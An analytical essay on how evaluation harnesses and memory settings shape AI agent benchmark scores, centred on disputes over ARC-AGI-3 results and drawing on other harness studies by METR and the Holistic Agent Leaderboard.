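| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the standard harness but by only three points in the adapter, partly because a model that already scores 97% has little room to improve. In the adapter, the run at maximum effort cost 26% less than the run with no reasoning.

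The bottom row is puzzling. If "none" really turns private reasoning off, Astra had no reasoning to retain, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The gain presumably came from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, which is odd. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of this may be chance.

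Small differences in the adapter column are almost meaningless. Each of the 55 games counts for 1.8 percentage points, so the gap between 98.0% and 99.9% is about one game.

At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". An article on the technology site TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, objected that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared this score with Sol's 7.8%. Sol had earned its score in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7% that Astra scored in that harness.

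That comparison also counts against TNW's headline, because both the model and the harness had large effects. Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness added 55 points. Replacing the standard harness with the adapter added 36 points for Astra at maximum effort, and the equivalent change added 25 for Sol on the public games.

### What the rankings mean

Later models show the same split. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same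 setup.

Fable 5.2 leads by about nine points when both models use the same harness, but comparing OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 79% gives the opposite order. Neither comparison shows which model would do better if each had the memory features that suit it best. That would require a score for Fable 5.2 in its own adapter.

Broader measures also show smaller differences between models than ARC-AGI-3 does. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. On software engineering alone, Astra trailed Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis's index gave Astra and Sol the same score, according to TNW. Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it was ahead on unfamiliar games with fixed rules, but much weaker evidence that it was far ahead in general.

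### Why ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness

ARC Prize gave every model so little help because, according to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark should measure a model's general intelligence and not the human intelligence that went into a system built for the games. To show that a system can score high without general intelligence, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

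A harness meant to be general can still help far more on some games than on others. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On BP35, the game with changing gravity, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness evidently contained a strategy that suited TR87 but didn't help on BP35.

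The paper concluded from this that specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because their success does not carry over to new games. Two games and one model are thin evidence, but the point is hard to dispute when a person has written the winning strategy into the software.

The other conclusion was that the format in which models received the games did not limit their performance. Opus 4.6's success on TR87 supports this for one game, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that the conclusion was wrong for Sol, whose score tripled without any strategy from a human.

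By the definition used here, the official leaderboard did use a harness, although the paper says it would not. Some software had to pass the model's replies from one turn to the next and decide when to drop old messages. ARC Prize's choices about memory did not look like choices, which probably made their effect harder to notice.

François Chollet made a more useful distinction in his July reply to OpenAI, The Decoder reports. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if different companies' models ran with different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's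 interface already had, which would have made the official comparison unequal too.

After Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled, because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

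### The 99.95% claim for Claude Opus 5

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a far larger gain from a harness. It reports that Opus 5 completed every level when run with Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The model's official score was 30.16%.

The post does not state which set of games the agent played, but it reports that the agent wrote 734 programs "across 25 games". The public set has 25 games and the semi-private set has 55, so the 99.95% is almost certainly a public score. Because the 30.16% is a semi-private score, the difference between the two does not measure what the harness added.

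It also isn't clear whether the public or private games are easier. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that the private games are significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's scores in the official harness fit the paper's claim better.

Besides giving Opus 5 a memory, the harness saved each board in a file and kept a log of the whole game. Opus 5 could search the log, write programs to test ideas about the rules, and submit several moves at once. Strands describes this as the same minimal harness that developers use in real products. That may be true of the general toolkit, but the published code also includes instructions for playing these games, which bring the harness close to crossing Chollet's line. The instructions were adapted from PRO-LONG, a harness that ARC Prize had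 used in its own experiments.

Nothing in the post suggests that Opus 5 copied anyone's solutions, and completing all 25 games is still impressive for the whole system. Running the published code on the semi-private games would be a better test. ARC Prize's rules allow this for selected open-source entries, and public and semi-private ARC-AGI-3 scores count as agreeing if they are within 15 points of each other.

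### Other models, tasks and harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 might be an extreme case, so studies that combined several models with several harnesses are a useful comparison. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 attempts in total.

On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, which controls a browser through software, while OpenAI's models did better with the SeeAct harness, which works from screenshots. Choosing either harness as the standard would therefore have favoured one company's models.

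Kapoor and colleagues also compared specialised harnesses with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on a software benchmark, but the general-purpose one was usually cheaper. As on ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning did not reliably help, leaving accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

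One of their examples is less convincing. They attribute to the harness a ninefold difference in cost between two runs whose accuracy differed by two percentage points. But the cheaper run used GPT-5 with SeeAct and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse, so the model differed too.

Some harnesses hindered agents. In about 40% of failed attempts on three of the benchmarks, the agent had encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On one benchmark, the instructions called for a blank answer if agents could not find the information, while the harness required an answer marked as false. Some models lost points because they returned an explanation. A customer-service harness gave agents an unfair advantage because its prompt contained actual questions from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying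 for the runs, and discarded the results.

METR's comparison suggests the opposite. Many people suspected that METR's time horizons were too short because it used its own fairly simple harnesses instead of commercial coding agents. To test this, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

METR's harness for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Its harness for GPT-5 was Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what you would expect if the harness made no difference. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

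METR also tested whether the token budget was limiting Claude Code's performance by raising it from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. In earlier trials with other models, the commercial harnesses had not produced major improvements either.

A polished commercial product might not help in such a test because people use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and nobody was there to answer. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

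The result does not rule out a moderate effect. Time horizons have wide margins of error, and METR thought a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do better there, though probably not by more than a factor of two. METR had also compared the commercial products with whichever of its own harnesses seemed to suit each model, which preliminary results suggested was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

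Hardy and colleagues analysed a larger set of results from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and measured how closely different harnesses agreed on the ranking of the same models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on the benchmark about reproducing papers. The low figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. They also found that changing the harness often changed which tasks an agent solved without changing its overall score much. METR's null result does not rule out differences of that kind.

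The harness does not always matter as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3, probably because its effect is largest when it removes something the task requires. A model playing an unfamiliar game has to remember what it has learned, but the standard harness deletes most of the reasoning in which it worked this out. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in the files it edits, so a poor memory hurts it less. The same explanation also fits PROBE, the office benchmark, where GPT-5-mini's score fell sharply when it had to search for documents it had previously been able to read in full.

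### Whether agent scores measure the setup

A sceptic can now make a serious case against using agent scores as evidence of intelligence:

1. At low effort, changing the harness took the same model from 17.5% to 98.0% on the same games.
2. No harness is neutral, because each one has to determine what the model remembers, which tools it has and when it must stop.
3. People make those choices, sometimes with a strong interest in the result.
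4. So an agent score reflects the choices of the people who set up the test more than the intelligence of the model.

The same reasoning applies to deployed agents, whose users also limit what the agents may do without permission. It applies to low scores as well as high ones. Sol's 7.8%, for example, was a very poor measure of how well it could learn new games.

The software around a model does not fully explain the differences in scores. In the same standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol, and the people who set up the test cannot explain that difference. Good memory settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games at every effort level.

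What the harness contributes also matters. The adapter kept only Astra's own reasoning and a summary of its own moves, so the understanding of the games had to come from Astra. The Duke harness supplied a strategy, the faulty customer-service harness supplied test questions, and the researchers supplied the plan in the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment. The sceptic's conclusion is right about harnesses that supply this kind of help, because some of the intelligence behind the score belongs to the people who wrote them.

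A score from one harness still can't be treated as a fixed property of the model, so that part of the objection holds. Researchers have proposed three ways to deal with this.

#### Standardising the harness

Giving every model the same harness prevents companies from tuning the test in their favour. The test then measures how well models cope with that particular interface. In ARC Prize's case, that includes how well they choose what to write down, which is a useful skill. Outsiders can read these notes, but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

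Testing every model under the same conditions is not always fair. If everyone in a craft test gets right-handed scissors, left-handed people will do worse. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their reasoning from earlier turns, but the standard harness discards that reasoning after every move. The human players who set the baseline had no equivalent handicap, since they could remember their earlier thoughts.

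ARC Prize could answer that the prompt tells models their whole reply will carry over, so an intelligent model should put its plans there. Astra did this much better than Sol. The standard score then partly measures how well a model adapts to an unusual kind of amnesia. That is reasonable to test, but it isn't what most people think a game score measures.

Using several standard harnesses is better than using one. In a simplified form of the formula from Hardy and colleagues, with an unlimited supply of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

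R = V_M / (V_M + V_MH / n)

where V_M is the variation that comes from lasting differences between models, V_MH is the variation that comes from how well particular models suit particular harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. If the two sources of variation are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5, two give 0.67 and four give 0.8. More tasks are no substitute for more harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, an endless supply of them would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

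#### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that testers should stop trying to isolate the model from the software around it. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not be separable. A model without its tools also behaves differently from the product people use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and nobody tests each one separately to decide whether a person is intelligent.

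On this view, Astra with the adapter and Astra in the standard harness are two systems, and each score is correct for its own system. This is the right approach for someone deciding what to buy or how to regulate a product.

Evaluating a model together with its harness has drawbacks, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. The intelligence credited to the model would depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A quiz about historical events no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues recommend at least giving the same tools to the people the system is compared with. For Opus 5 with the Strands toolkit, that would mean letting human players write programs and search a complete log of their moves, which the people who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline could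 not do.

Whole-system testing also depends on keeping the tasks secret. Otherwise a system can score perfectly without intelligence, as ARC Prize's replay program does on the public games. DeepMind's protocol calls for private tasks, which the replay program would fail.

#### Reporting the best elicited result

Testers can instead try many setups and report the highest score. If the answers haven't leaked, the model can do at least that well with good support. This method comes closest to measuring capability, and it makes sense for dangerous abilities, where underestimating a model could lead to harm. It would have led to a much better judgement of Sol.

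The highest score is a poor basis for ranking models, however, because the winner may be the one whose developer tried hardest. More attempts also raise the maximum by luck, and Astra's 99.9% was the best of six adapter runs. TNW reported that a draft of the launch post, which OpenAI sent to journalists, had given 98.6%. That is the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The change is trivial here, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that "benchmaxxing", their term for rerunning tests under new conditions until the number improves, is a wider problem.

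ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, but all of Astra's runs cost more. A best score is much more informative if the tester reports how many setups they tried, what the harness contained and how much they spent.

The most informative evidence about general intelligence is a high score on unseen tasks in a harness that adds no knowledge of them, and Astra's adapter result is such a score. The standard result shows that Astra is less able when it has to manage its own memory through written notes, but it doesn't invalidate the adapter result.

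### How harness methods move into models

The line between model and harness also shifts over time. Researchers found in 2022 that language models gave better answers when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. The method was then part of the software around the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper recounts that OpenAI later developed the idea internally and released it in 2024 as part of o1, a model that reasoned without being prompted to.

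Developers have good reason to build a method into a model if it helps with many kinds of task. Building it in once gives it to every customer, and the model can learn through training when to use it. A strategy for one game offers no such benefit, so the paper predicts that only the most general ideas from harnesses will end up inside companies' models.

Retained reasoning and compaction seem to be partway through this move. They are settings in OpenAI's interface, so a tester can leave them off, but OpenAI trains its models with reasoning retained and uses both settings in its own products. If a future model always managed its memory this way, the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses might give nearly the same score.

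The standard harness would then no longer separate the model from its supporting software, and it may not fully separate them now. ARC Prize does not turn on any tools when it tests a model, but it acknowledges in its paper that the model could be using tools of its own behind its developer's interface, where testers cannot see them.
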